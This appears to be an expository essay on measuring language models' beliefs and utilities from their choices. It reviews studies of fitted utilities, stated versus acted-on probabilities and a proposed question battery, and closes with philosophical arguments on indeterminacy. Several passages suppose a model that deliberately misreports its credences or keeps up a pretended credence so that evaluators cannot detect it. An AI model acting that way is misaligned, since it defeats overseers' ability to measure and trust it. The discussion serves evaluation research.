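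### What else a logit gap contains

The match between logits and the random utility model is a mathematical identity, so it holds whatever the logits represent. A model asked whether the capital of France is (A) Paris or (B) London will give "A" a much higher logit. That gap reflects what the model has learned about France rather than a strong desire for Paris. Treating logits as utilities requires the further assumption that the gap between two labels' logits is proportional to how much more the model values one option than the other. Buchanan and Foster state this assumption, and their six checks test some of its consequences.

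Label bias can affect the logit gap. Suppose a model's logit for "A" is 2 higher than its logit for "B", and that this gap falls to 0 when the options swap places. Half the difference between the two gaps is 1, which is the part that comes from the options themselves. The remaining 1 in the original gap comes from the label or the position. This correction requires the bias to be the same in both orders. The bias can still vary between questions, and for one Qwen model the average bias changed direction with a different sample of assets.

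Swapping the options doesn't remove the influence of beliefs. If option A is a bet on rain, the part of the gap that moves with the option is proportional to *pv* − 1, so a large gap may come from a high credence in rain or a strong liking for concerts. Buchanan and Foster's questions reduce this problem by stating each asset's return and risk. But a model might still doubt the numbers, or choose the asset it thinks a financial adviser would recommend. Its logits would then look the same as those of a model that is itself averse to risk.

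Logits give a researcher exact choice probabilities without sampling. If the researcher instead samples 20 repeated answers, an observed share of 73% has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points.

### One utility scale for 500 outcomes

The best-known attempt to fit utilities to language models covers a much wider range of outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed pairs of these to 23 models and asked which state of the world they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair several times in each order and combined the counts.

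Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so the researchers chose pairs adaptively, concentrating on those likely to be most informative. They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, a random utility model with normally distributed disturbances. Each outcome x has an average utility μₓ and its own variance σₓ², and the model chooses x over y with probability

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two averages are 1 apart and both variances are 1, the better outcome wins 76% of the time. If one of the variances is 9, it wins only 62% of the time.

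The fitted utilities predicted larger models' choices more accurately. Larger models also produced fewer cycles among three outcomes, with a rate below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% for random choices. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the models valued lotteries as expected utility theory requires. They estimated the utility of a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, from the models' choices, then compared it with the average utility of its outcomes. The difference was smaller for more capable models. This is useful evidence because it checks the spacing of the utilities without relying only on the noise. But a model that placed every lottery halfway between its outcomes would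 also pass whenever the chances were equal.

In other lotteries, the models had to supply the chances themselves. In one comparison, the researchers set the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election against the average utility of individual candidates winning. The difference again shrank as models became more capable, but it also depends on the model's credence that each candidate will win.

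The most widely discussed results are exchange rates. GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. To calculate these rates, the researchers fitted curves of the form *k* ln N + *b* to the utility of N lives from each country. If *k* is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is *e* raised to the power (difference in *b*)/*k*. With *k* = 0.5, a difference in *b* of only 1.15 produces a rate of ten to one, and an error of 0.35 in that difference would double or halve the rate.

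Errors of this kind can arise from pooling answers from the two orders. In the logit model, suppose a model prefers one outcome by one noise unit and favours whichever option comes first by three units. It will choose the better outcome 98% of the time when it is first and 12% when it is second, or 55% overall. That share implies a gap of only 0.2. A true gap of 4 would shrink to about 1.9, so a preference four times as strong would look nine times as strong. Pooling the counts gets the direction of each preference right but distorts the gaps. Averaging the logits from the two orders, as Buchanan and Foster do, would recover gaps of exactly 1 and 4.

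### Later tests of these utilities

Mazeika and colleagues didn't let the models express indifference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared two scales for rating the value of lives in different countries. A four-point scale with no neutral answer produced a ranking of countries, as the original study had, but a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint produced very different results. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models and found that 48% to 100% of answers to questions about stated preferences were "equal preference" or "depends" when those answers were available. If an indifferent model consistently picks the same country when forced to choose, the fitted utilities will show a preference the model doesn't have.

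The fitted utilities might also describe a model in a particular situation rather than the model in general. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's ranking of countries changed with its deployment context. The paper extends the test to 50 outcomes, including the model's own shutdown, and fits separate utilities for each context. It avoids rescaling each set around its own average, because that could hide real changes in how much the model values all the outcomes.

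Newer models still pass the original test. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models in four domains and predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices, but it also reports a gap between these utilities and how the models behave.

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) used a harder test. The researchers took outcomes from the original study and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, changing only the feature that made it desirable or undesirable. A separate model, GPT-5.5, checked the order of the versions, and 100 sets of seven passed. The researchers then compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. If a model has a stable utility function, a better version should never win less often than a worse one against the same alternative.

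| Model | Sets in the right order, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three models, but the largest was less consistent than the middle one, contrary to the earlier finding that coherence increases with scale. Because one small dip among seven win rates counts as a failure, an agent with stable utilities and random disturbances could fail the test often. Exact tests have the same weakness. However, the models ran at temperature zero, which should have removed most of the randomness.

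GPT-5.4 Mini appeared in both of the last two studies. Its fitted utilities predicted 94.3% of held-back choices, although nearly half of its sets of win rates were out of order when it answered without reasoning. Both results can be true because many pairs of unrelated outcomes are probably far apart in utility, so a rough ranking predicts most of the choices between them. Comparing slightly different versions of one outcome requires precise utilities. Ford and colleagues used the models' average answers to reject a single utility function, so random answers can't explain every inconsistency.

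### Estimating preferences and errors together

So far, every choice that falls short of the highest utility has counted as noise. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) also allows for more specific errors. Its agents can give less weight to later rounds of a game, sometimes plan only one round ahead, tend to repeat their previous action, or occasionally *lapse* (choose completely at random).

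These errors can greatly change what a choice reveals. In a simple version of one of their games, two players can contribute tokens over two rounds. Each token returns 0.6 to the player who contributes it and gives 0.8 to the other. In the second round, the partner copies what the agent did in the first. The agent puts weight *a* on its partner's earnings and 1 − *a* on its own.

If the agent contributes a token in the first round, it loses 0.4 and its partner gains 0.8. In the second round the partner returns the favour, so the agent gains 0.8 and the partner loses 0.4. Both end up 0.4 ahead, so an agent that plans for both rounds should contribute for any value of *a*. For an agent that considers only the first round, contributing changes its utility by 0.8*a* − 0.4(1 − *a*), or 1.2*a* − 0.4, so it should refuse if *a* is below 1/3.

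| Errors the observer allows | Values of *a* that fit |
|---|---|
| None | none |
| Planning only one round ahead | 0 to 1/3 |
| Lapses | 0 to 1 |

Repeated choices narrow the range but don't remove the problem. Suppose that in the last round, where planning ahead makes no difference, the agent contributes a token 27% of the time. If the noise scale is 0.1 and the agent never lapses, *a* must be 0.25. If it may lapse up to half the time, *a* can be anything from 0.07 to 0.25, because its deliberate choices may be more selfish than its choices overall. If the noise scale is also unknown, *a* can be anything from 0 to almost 1/3.

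Abels and colleagues estimated all these quantities together for three models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The models played three games that involved their own earnings, a partner's earnings, the gap between the two, and the environment. Each game had 500 scenarios, and the researchers repeated 100 of them ten times to help measure noise and lapses. Final rounds helped separate selfishness from short-sightedness. When several explanations fit the data, the starting assumptions favoured agents that planned fully and chose precisely. The reported ranges are therefore narrower than the set of all preferences and errors that fit the data.

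The joint model predicted new choices better than one that assumed near-perfect planning and choice. In 15 standard questionnaire tests of their preferences, all three tested models gave about equal weight to their own and another person's earnings, but the joint model estimated that they gave close to zero weight to their partner's earnings in the games. Even in the final round, the tested models earned more for themselves than their questionnaire answers predicted, so poor planning can't be the whole explanation.

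The researchers also told the models to adopt particular priorities, so that they could compare the estimates with those priorities. The estimates matched the instructions broadly but not exactly. When a model was told to care only about the environment, the average estimated weight on the environment was 0.99 in a game about preventing a shared loss, but only 0.42 in a game about managing a shared resource. The model may have interpreted the instruction differently in the two games, or the fitted utility function may have omitted something that mattered in one of them.

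Abels and colleagues acknowledge that joint estimation doesn't uniquely separate preferences from decision errors. They avoided another complication by telling each model exactly how its partner would behave. With an unfamiliar partner, a model might refuse to contribute because it expected nothing in return, and an observer who ignored that expectation could mistake the refusal for selfishness.

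## Separating credence from utility in language models

Beliefs and wants are just as hard to tell apart when a language model makes a medical diagnosis, but there the problem fits in one line. Let *p* be the model's credence that a patient is ill, *F* the cost it assigns to a false positive (diagnosing a healthy patient), and *M* the cost it assigns to a false negative (missing an ill one). Diagnosing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and not diagnosing has an expected cost of *pM*. The model should therefore diagnose when

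*p* ≥ *F* / (*F* + *M*).

A diagnosis shows that the model's credence is at or above this threshold, but not what the credence or the threshold is. Here are two models that both diagnose the same patient.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that the patient is ill | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Cost of a miss, if a false alarm costs 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Threshold | 0.14 | 0.5 |
| Expected cost of diagnosing | 0.8 | 0.4 |
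| Expected cost of not diagnosing | 1.2 | 0.6 |

If a hospital told both models to treat the two errors as equally bad, the first would stop diagnosing this patient and the second would carry on.

Observing more patients may not help distinguish the two models. A model diagnoses when its odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplied by *M*/*F* are at least 1. The second model's odds are six times the first's (3/2 instead of 1/4), which exactly offsets the smaller loss it assigns to a miss. If its odds are six times as high for every patient, the two models will always make the same diagnosis. The same constant factor prevents bets from revealing state-dependent utility. An observer needs other evidence about the model's credence or losses.

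### Asking for the probability

The simplest strategy is to ask the model how likely the illness is, then infer the costs from its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tried this on four clinical tasks concerning heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. They gave a model a description of a patient and asked for the probability of a condition. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same description and asked for a decision.

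The model could also defer, which adds a third loss. Suppose the loss is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a miss and 0.5 for deferring. The model should then rule out the condition if *p* is below 0.125, diagnose it if *p* is above 0.5, and defer in between. An observer who knows these two thresholds can work out how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. At the upper threshold, a 0.5 chance of a false alarm is as bad as deferring. At the lower threshold, a 0.125 chance of a miss is as bad as deferring. A miss must therefore be four times as bad as a false alarm.

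Real decisions don't switch so sharply, so the researchers fitted a logit model, which gives the ratios between the costs but not their absolute size. They also asked each language model what costs it would use, for the task in general and for particular patients. The table shows how many of the language models' decisions each set of costs predicts.

| Model | Fitted costs | Costs stated for the task | Costs stated for the patient |
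|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82% | 24% | 28% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73% | 41% | 32% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | 55% | 60% |

The models often exaggerated how much worse they considered a miss than a false alarm. The researchers chose the fitted utilities to match the decisions, which gave those utilities an advantage in this comparison, but they did barely better than Llama's own statements about particular patients.

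Predictions can also match a model's decisions well but reveal very little about its utilities. In some tasks, several models deferred on almost every patient. A deferral penalty close to zero predicts those decisions almost perfectly, whatever weight the model gives a miss relative to a false alarm.

Yamin and colleagues checked whether errors in the reported probabilities would affect their results. Random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the typical cost ratio by at most 2.5%. Averaging five reports for each patient changed the ratio by less than 2%.

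Systematic errors are more serious. Suppose a model weights a miss four times as heavily as a false alarm, and so diagnoses whenever its credence reaches 0.2. If it reports 0.5 whenever its credence is 0.2, its threshold will appear to be 0.5, and the observer will conclude that it weights the two errors equally. Neither check would detect the misreporting.

The same ambiguity affects *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), which asked newer models whether to send patients to an emergency department, using 1,248 variants of written cases. Without instructions on how bad each error was, the models' decisions implied that a miss was worse than an unnecessary referral, but how much worse varied with the model and how much it reasoned. Later instructions specified how bad a miss was relative to an unnecessary referral, with ratios from 1:100 to 100:1.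 GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned first generally followed these ratios closely. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction, but their fitted ratios covered a narrower range than the stated ones.

Claude may have applied the instructions only partially. But the same pattern would appear if it followed them perfectly and reported probabilities too close to 50%. For example, suppose the odds it acts on are the square of the odds it reports. If it is told that a miss is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, it should refer a patient when the odds it acts on reach 1/100. Its reported odds at that point are 1/10, so the fitted ratio is only 10.

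### When changing one part changes the other

If a model's credence and utilities are separate, giving it a better probability should change its decisions without changing its utilities. Yamin and colleagues tested this by telling models the estimated true probability for each patient and predicting how much their decisions would improve if their utilities stayed the same. The correlation between predicted and actual improvements was −0.26, so larger predicted improvements tended to go with smaller actual ones.

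When the researchers used costs fitted to the new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.75. This is an easier test, since the costs were fitted to the same decisions they were used to predict. But the result supports the conclusion that the models' decision rule had changed, with the models acting as if deferring had become more costly.

The wording of the question suggests another explanation. The researchers asked whether the model could make a decision and counted "No" as deferring. A stated probability may make a model less likely to answer "No" because it has more to base a decision on, even if its penalty for deferring is unchanged. On either explanation, a penalty fitted without a stated probability may not apply when the model is given one.

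Mentioning costs can also change a model's reported credence. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six small Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models on cases from 20 datasets, keeping the evidence the same while varying the costs and the description of the decision. Introducing payoffs shifted the reported probabilities by 0.10 to 0.27 beyond what random sampling would explain. When the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same reply.

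Reasoning before answering reduced such contradictions to between 5% and 8% for three of the models. The researchers also trained the models to keep their original probabilities and choose accordingly. This brought the rate below 2% for the same three models when they reasoned first on familiar kinds of question. But the training used each model's own earlier reports as the correct credences, so it would preserve any systematic error in them.

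### Whether the report is the credence behind the choice

The first strategy works only if the probability a model reports is the one that guides its decisions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) proposes two tests of whether it is, neither of which requires knowing the model's utilities.

One test is whether the reported probability reflects all the model's information about the outcome. Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of illness for each of 100 patients and diagnoses half of them as ill. If 40% of the patients it diagnosed are actually ill, compared with 20% of the others, its decisions used information that its reports left out. The other test is whether the model's decisions shift in a consistent direction as the reported probability rises.

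The researchers used the same four tasks and four models as the study of fitted costs. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, though often by a small margin. Adding the decision to the report reduced the error in predicting the outcome by about 15% on average for Llama and 5% to 6% for the other models. On the second test, nine combinations showed a clear shift in the right direction, and only Llama on the fever task clearly violated the condition.

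A model can fail the first test even if its reports are honest. When researchers repeated the question, the reported probabilities typically varied by about 0.1. If each report is a noisy reading of a stable credence, a decision based on that credence will contain some information that the report lacks.

Utilities that differ between patients could also produce a failure. A model might assign a lower utility to missing an illness in an old patient than in a young one. If old patients are also more often ill, its decisions will help predict illness even given its reports. Yamin and colleagues rule this out by assuming that utility depends only on the decision and whether the patient is ill. Without that restriction, an observer could explain any decisions by giving each patient a separate utility function.

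Passing both tests doesn't show that the reports are right, either. A model that always reports the square of its credence would do as well as an honest one, because squaring keeps the probabilities in the same order and loses no information. If it made a diagnosis whenever its credence was above 0.5, its threshold would appear to be 0.25, and the observer would conclude that it considers a miss three times as bad as a false alarm. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out deliberate misreporting.

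Bets give more direct evidence that models' choices don't match their reported beliefs. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models how likely various future events were, then showed them market odds and asked them to bet. No model bet in line with its reported beliefs more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet against theirs more than half the time. Most of the models reliably chose the right side when the event was a fair coin toss.

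Seeing the market odds might have changed the models' beliefs, but moving part of the way towards the market's probability wouldn't make a model switch sides. The sides the models took under two different instructions about utility had a correlation of about 0.9, so the bets weren't random. Pal and colleagues suggest that the methods for measuring belief may be flawed, or that the models may not have a fixed confidence that guides their actions.

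In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found much better agreement. They offered models a series of programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models overestimated their chances, but their decisions were roughly consistent with expected utility given those estimates. Since each model gave its estimates and decisions in the same conversation, it may have matched its decisions to the numbers it had just given.

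One result from Barkan and colleagues also shows that consistent answers can be ambiguous. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far fewer contracts, although its reported chance of success fell only slightly. They interpret this as strong risk aversion, but the model would have behaved the same way if the credence behind its decisions had fallen much further than the credence it reported.

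A model's reported confidence may even partly reflect its willingness to act. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions, rate their confidence, and later decide whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know." In most tests, the ratings predicted that decision better than they predicted whether the answer was correct. The models' calibrated probabilities for the answer options didn't reliably show this pattern.

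If reports about patients work the same way, the first strategy could hide a model's caution. Suppose a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss under the model's utilities, so it diagnoses only when its credence reaches 0.8. If caution also makes it divide its reported odds by four, it will report 0.5 at a credence of 0.8. Compared with its reports, its decisions will then look as if the two errors were equally bad under its utilities.

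Checking a model's stated probabilities against what happened doesn't establish whether its actions fit them. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) points out that a model's actions can fit its stated probabilities even when those probabilities are inaccurate, and that a model with accurate probabilities can act incoherently. In Pal and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of stated probabilities was only weakly related to consistency between beliefs and actions.

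### Inferring a hidden credence from many answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) assume that a hidden credence for each case influences all the model's answers about that case, including its reported probability. They don't treat any single answer as the model's credence.

They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the hidden-role game Werewolf was a werewolf, and which of two versions of a social science experiment had the higher average result. For every case, the researchers asked for 16 answers:

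- three judgments of probability, given as a number, a verbal rating and a choice of range
- one plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient
- four decisions with a stated probability threshold
- four bets with stated payoffs
- four decisions with stated costs for the two errors

The last three groups have the same threshold. For example, the researchers could tell a model to screen if the probability of disease is at least 10%, offer a bet that gains 9 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 otherwise, or state that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. An agent that maximizes expected points should switch at 10% in all three.

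Let *z* be the hidden credence for a case. For each yes-or-no question, Smolin and Wilder assume that

log odds of answering yes = α + β × log odds of *z*,

where β is positive. Each question has its own α and β. Together they determine the switching point, which is the value of *z* at which yes and no are equally likely, and β determines how sharply the answers change around it. With α = 2.2 and β = 1, the model switches at about 0.1 and says yes 69% of the time when *z* is 0.2. With α = 4.4 and β = 2, the switching point is the same, but it says yes 84% of the time when *z* is 0.2.

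The researchers estimated these numbers from one set of cases, then tested them on others. For each new case, they inferred *z* from the three probability judgments to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred it from the decisions to predict the judgments.

| | Most capable models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of cases whose held-out answers the method ranked correctly | about 80% to 95% | far fewer |
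| Variation in held-out answers explained | about 60% to 90% | far less |
| Variation explained in new framings, new domains or both | about 60% to 80% | far less |
| Predictive power retained using only the reported number | over 90% for the best | much less |

In the tests with new framings, the researchers estimated the parameters from two of the three matched groups and predicted answers in the third. This would have been impossible if a model's answers to the different types of question were unrelated. The results are therefore good evidence that the most capable models' answers have a common source, at least for isolated decisions about events that either happen or don't.

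### What gives the hidden number its meaning

A hidden number can predict answers without representing a belief, so successful prediction isn't enough to make it a credence. For example, sixteen yes-or-no answers can be written as one 16-digit binary number. If the observer allowed any relationship between the hidden number and the answers, the hidden number could encode all sixteen this way.

Smolin and Wilder rule this out with three restrictions. The hidden number must account for all the connections between a model's answers about a case. A higher number must make a yes more likely for every question. The relationship between the number and the chance of a yes must follow the simple formula above. They tried more flexible curves and a second hidden number, but neither noticeably improved the predictions.

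These restrictions still don't determine the scale of the hidden credences. If we double the odds of every hidden credence and lower each α to compensate, the formula predicts the same decisions. Smolin and Wilder therefore use the reported probabilities to set the scale, assuming that the reports for cases with a hidden credence of *z* average *z*. This handles random errors in the reports, but if a model systematically reports odds that are double what they should be, the estimates of *z* will be too high as well.

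The questions with stated thresholds provide a partial check. If a model reported doubled odds but correctly followed an instruction to screen at 10%, it would appear to switch at about 18%. The switching points of GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models examined in detail, were close to the stated thresholds. Those of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B depended more on the framing and were often higher for bets than for equivalent decisions. No single correction to the reports could remove that difference.

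This check doesn't fully identify how a model weighs misses against false alarms in a plain decision. If a model switches at 0.25 when asked simply whether to screen a patient, the threshold formula implies that it treats a miss as three times as bad as a false alarm. But that assumes it uses the same credence as when it receives explicit instructions. It would give the same answers if it used lower odds for plain decisions and treated a miss as correspondingly worse.

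### What each strategy assumes

| | Report, then infer costs | Hidden credence |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as the credence | The number the model reports | A number inferred from many answers |
| Random errors in the reports | Affect the credence unless the observer averages them out | The observer estimates them |
| Systematic errors in the reports | Distort the costs | Distort the scale, and therefore the costs |
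| What must stay the same across cases | The costs | The α and β of each question |
| Data required | As little as one report and one decision per case | Many answers per case |

For the strongest models, the simpler strategy of using the reported number keeps most of the predictive power of using all the answers. Inferring a hidden credence helps more for weaker models, but their answers are less consistent with any single credence. Neither strategy can correct a systematic error in the reports unless the observer has another way to set the scale.

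### A small battery

Comparisons with stated chances can provide that scale. Suppose a language model reviews programs and either flags each one for an engineer or approves it. A researcher wants to know how likely the model thinks each program is to fail a hidden test, and how bad it considers a missed failure compared with an unnecessary review. The following battery uses 40 programs and a new conversation for each question.

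| Part | Question | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | How likely is this program to fail? | 4 per program |
| Matched prizes | Would you rather a distant museum received a donation if this program fails, or received it with a 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% or 70% chance? | 10 per program |
| Prize check | Half the programs in a batch fail. Would you rather the museum received the donation if a random one fails, or if it passes? | 20 in total |
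| Stated chances | In a batch, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% or 70% of programs fail. Would you flag or approve one without seeing it? | 100 in total |
| Plain decisions | Would you flag or approve this program? | 6 per program |
| Stated costs | Would you flag or approve this program if a missed failure were 2, 4, 9 or 19 times as bad as an unnecessary review? | 8 per program |

That makes 1,240 questions. Except for the reports, the researcher asks half the questions of each kind with the options in one order and half with the order reversed.

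**Questions that isolate credence.** Choices with matched prizes narrow the model's credence to a range, such as 0.2 to 0.4, just as the earlier choices between a bet on rain and a stated chance of the same prize did. The model's reports can suggest where in that range the credence lies, but a report outside it, such as 0.7, would suggest that the reports use a different scale.

The matched prizes rely on the assumptions that the model believes the stated chances and that it values the donation equally whether or not the program fails. The prize check tests the second assumption. If the model strongly prefers the donation to be made when the program fails, that would suggest that the matched prizes overstate its credence that the program fails.

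When a question states the chance of failure instead of showing a program, the model has no program to judge, so its answers depend on how bad it considers each kind of error. If it flags at 20% but approves at 10%, its threshold is between the two, which means it considers a missed failure between four and nine times as bad as an unnecessary review. Applying this ratio to programs the model can see assumes that it weighs the errors the same way there. The finding that supplied probabilities changed models' decision rules gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

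The plain decisions test that assumption by linking costs to credences. A model with this threshold should flag a program if it assigns it a credence between 0.2 and 0.4, and approve it if the credence is less than 0.1. Either decision fits a credence between 0.1 and 0.2, so the observer would learn little without adding more stated chances in that range.

Suppose the model instead approves the program with a credence between 0.2 and 0.4. It may be using a lower credence when it reviews code, or it may consider missed failures less serious than its answers about batches implied. The questions that state how bad a missed failure is can help separate these explanations. If the model flags the program whether a missed failure is 4, 9 or 19 times as bad, it is applying a credence of at least 0.2, so the second explanation is more likely. If it approves the program even at 19 times, it is either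 using a credence below 0.05 or failing to apply the stated ratio.

Repeating a question averages out random variation, and reversing the order of the options cancels a constant bias towards one position or label. Neither corrects a systematic error in the reported probabilities. The matched prizes appear only once in each order, so if the two answers disagree, the researcher should leave that comparison unresolved or repeat it more times.

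The researcher holds out the plain decisions on ten programs and all the answers with stated costs, then predicts them from the rest of the battery. The predictions should beat a simple rule such as always predicting a flag, which is right 90% of the time if the model flags 90% of programs. The answers with stated costs are a particularly useful test because each stated cost sets a threshold in advance, leaving the researcher no parameter to adjust.

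Failed predictions would show that the fitted credences and costs don't carry over to new questions. Successful predictions would support the fitted values, but couldn't rule out another combination of credences and costs that predicts the same answers. A model that pretended to have a different credence throughout the battery could also answer as predicted, and the researcher would need to observe decisions outside the battery to detect the pretense.

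## Whether the remaining range is ignorance or indeterminacy

A range of credences can remain because the observer hasn't asked enough questions. If an agent's choices so far place its credence in rain between 0.3 and 0.4, asking it to choose between a bet on rain and a 35% chance of the same prize would halve the range.

Other differences would stay hidden however many questions the observer asked. In an earlier example, a language model was indifferent between $100 for its team if its program had a bug and $100 if it didn't. The model might have a credence of 0.5 in a bug and value money equally either way, or it might have a credence of 0.4 and value money 1.5 times as much if there is a bug. Both descriptions rank every bet on the bug the same way. Asking the model to imagine that a coin decides whether the bug exists might distinguish the two, but its answer would be closer to testimony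 than to a choice.

More questions would therefore narrow the range for rain but not for the bug. Either the model has a definite credence in a bug, which we can't learn from its bets, or there is no fact about which description is right.

### The argument for indeterminacy

The case for saying that there is no such fact is short:

1. An agent's dispositions to choose fix its credences and desires.
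2. Even the full set of those dispositions fits several pairs of credences and utilities.
3. So there is no fact about which of those pairs is the agent's.

The philosopher David Lewis gave a general argument for the second premise, and Elliott (2021) works through it with numbers in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*. The argument concerns possibilities that the agent can neither influence nor ever tell apart. Suppose a spacecraft has permanently lost contact, and two agents have the following credences and values for what happens to it next.

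| | First agent: credence, value | Second agent: credence, value |
|---|---|---|
| It burns up | 0.1, 3 | 0.3, 7 |
| It drifts forever | 0.2, 6 | 0.3, 7 |
| It lands on a planet | 0.3, 9 | 0, 5 |

The first agent considers a landing the most likely and the best of the three outcomes, while the second is certain it won't happen and would like it least. But both have a total credence of 0.6 in the three outcomes and value them at 7 on average. They agree on the other possibilities, which make up the remaining 0.4. Nothing the agents could do or observe distinguishes the three outcomes, so the agents would act alike whatever they learned.

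Savage's theorem seems to contradict this, since it derives a unique credence function from preferences. Elliott's explanation is that Lewis considered what an agent would do if its evidence were different, whereas the theorem relies on what the agent would choose if its options were different. Elliott argues that choices under altered options don't reliably reveal the agent's actual preferences, because they don't fit any plausible account of how beliefs change. To choose between two options it ranks low, an agent must first come to believe that the better ones are unavailable.

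Questions put to a language model have a related problem. The question of whether a museum should receive a donation if a program fails may lead the model to suspect that the program is faulty or that someone is testing the model. Its answer then reflects its credence after reading the question.

### Whether dispositions to choose fix the attitudes

For de Finetti and Savage, being more confident of rain than of snow is, roughly, preferring a dollar bet on rain to a dollar bet on snow. Konek contrasts this with a realist view, on which judgments of likelihood help explain preferences but don't consist in them. For a realist, two people in a state of nirvana could both be indifferent between every prospect and the status quo, yet disagree about whether rain is likelier than snow. If preferences fixed credences, they couldn't disagree, because their preferences are the same.

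Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, give a stranger example. Sherlock Holmes maximizes expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty, while his preferences stay the same. He now believes a certain plan would endanger Irene Adler and attaches a high utility to endangering her, but he still prefers a plan that keeps her safe. A representation theorem would assign him his old credences and utilities, since it uses only his preferences.

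Meacham and Weisberg answer that the objection that nobody could be in such a state is a further claim about how beliefs, desires and preferences are connected, and that this claim faces a dilemma. If the claim is empirical, the evidence is against it. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would sooner leave the room than brush one off their desk. Many will drive across town to pay $40 for groceries instead of $50, but not to pay $2,285 for a computer instead of $2,295. One could invent utilities that fit such choices, but they would have to include every impulse and bias, which isn't what people ordinarily mean by desire.

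If the claim is instead a definition, evidence can't refute it. But then we have no reason to think the quantities it defines are the beliefs and desires we wanted to know about. *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (Easwaran 2014) similarly argues that nothing in these theorems indicates that the probabilities they construct are the agent's degrees of belief. The definition would also make decision theory useless as advice, because anyone with credences and utilities in the defined sense would already be maximizing expected utility.

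These objections work well against defining credence by a representation theorem, but are weaker against the view that behaviour in a broader sense fixes what an agent believes. Holmes after the blow would presumably say, fear and be surprised by different things, and all of that is behaviour too.

A realist also has to say what fixes an agent's credences if its choices don't. With a language model, researchers can look inside. Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that there is strong evidence that language models represent the world internally. In one example, researchers trained a model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They then trained a *probe*, a separate small program that reads a model's internal activity, to guess whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

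Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about whether models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires also require. They find the models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

Even if realism is correct, the range for the bug might reflect indeterminacy rather than ignorance. The model's internal activity may distinguish "probably fine" from "probably broken" without distinguishing 0.4 from 0.5. And even if a probe found a number that rose with the chance of a bug, the researcher would still need a reason to read it as a probability rather than, say, the square of a probability.

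### Constraints beyond choice

An observer can also question whether several pairs remain once everything relevant is considered. Lewis thought that the correct interpretation must also be charitable, in that it should give the agent attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who had lived its life, so he didn't conclude that beliefs and desires were wildly indeterminate.

Charity counts against the second agent in the spacecraft example. No evidence could have ruled out a landing, so the agent's certainty is hard to justify. But charity doesn't obviously favour the first agent over a third, which has a credence of 0.2 in each outcome and assigns them values of 6, 7 and 8. This agent also has a total credence of 0.6 and an average value of 7. Elliott notes that Lewis said little about what the extra constraints were, and gave little argument that they would narrow the possibilities enough.

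The constraints can also conflict. In the bug example, simplicity favours a credence of 0.5, since that description needs only one utility function for money. But if the model has read that four in ten similar programs contain a bug, agreement with that evidence favours 0.4. Without an agreed way to weigh simplicity against evidence, the two descriptions may still tie.

The model's verbal reports could help decide between the two descriptions. Baccelli points out that excluding them is a substantial restriction, which economists accept because they want to infer beliefs from choices alone. If the model reports a credence of 0.4 and explains that a bug would leave the team with bills to pay, that supports the more complicated description, though not conclusively, because models' reports can differ systematically from the credences behind their decisions.

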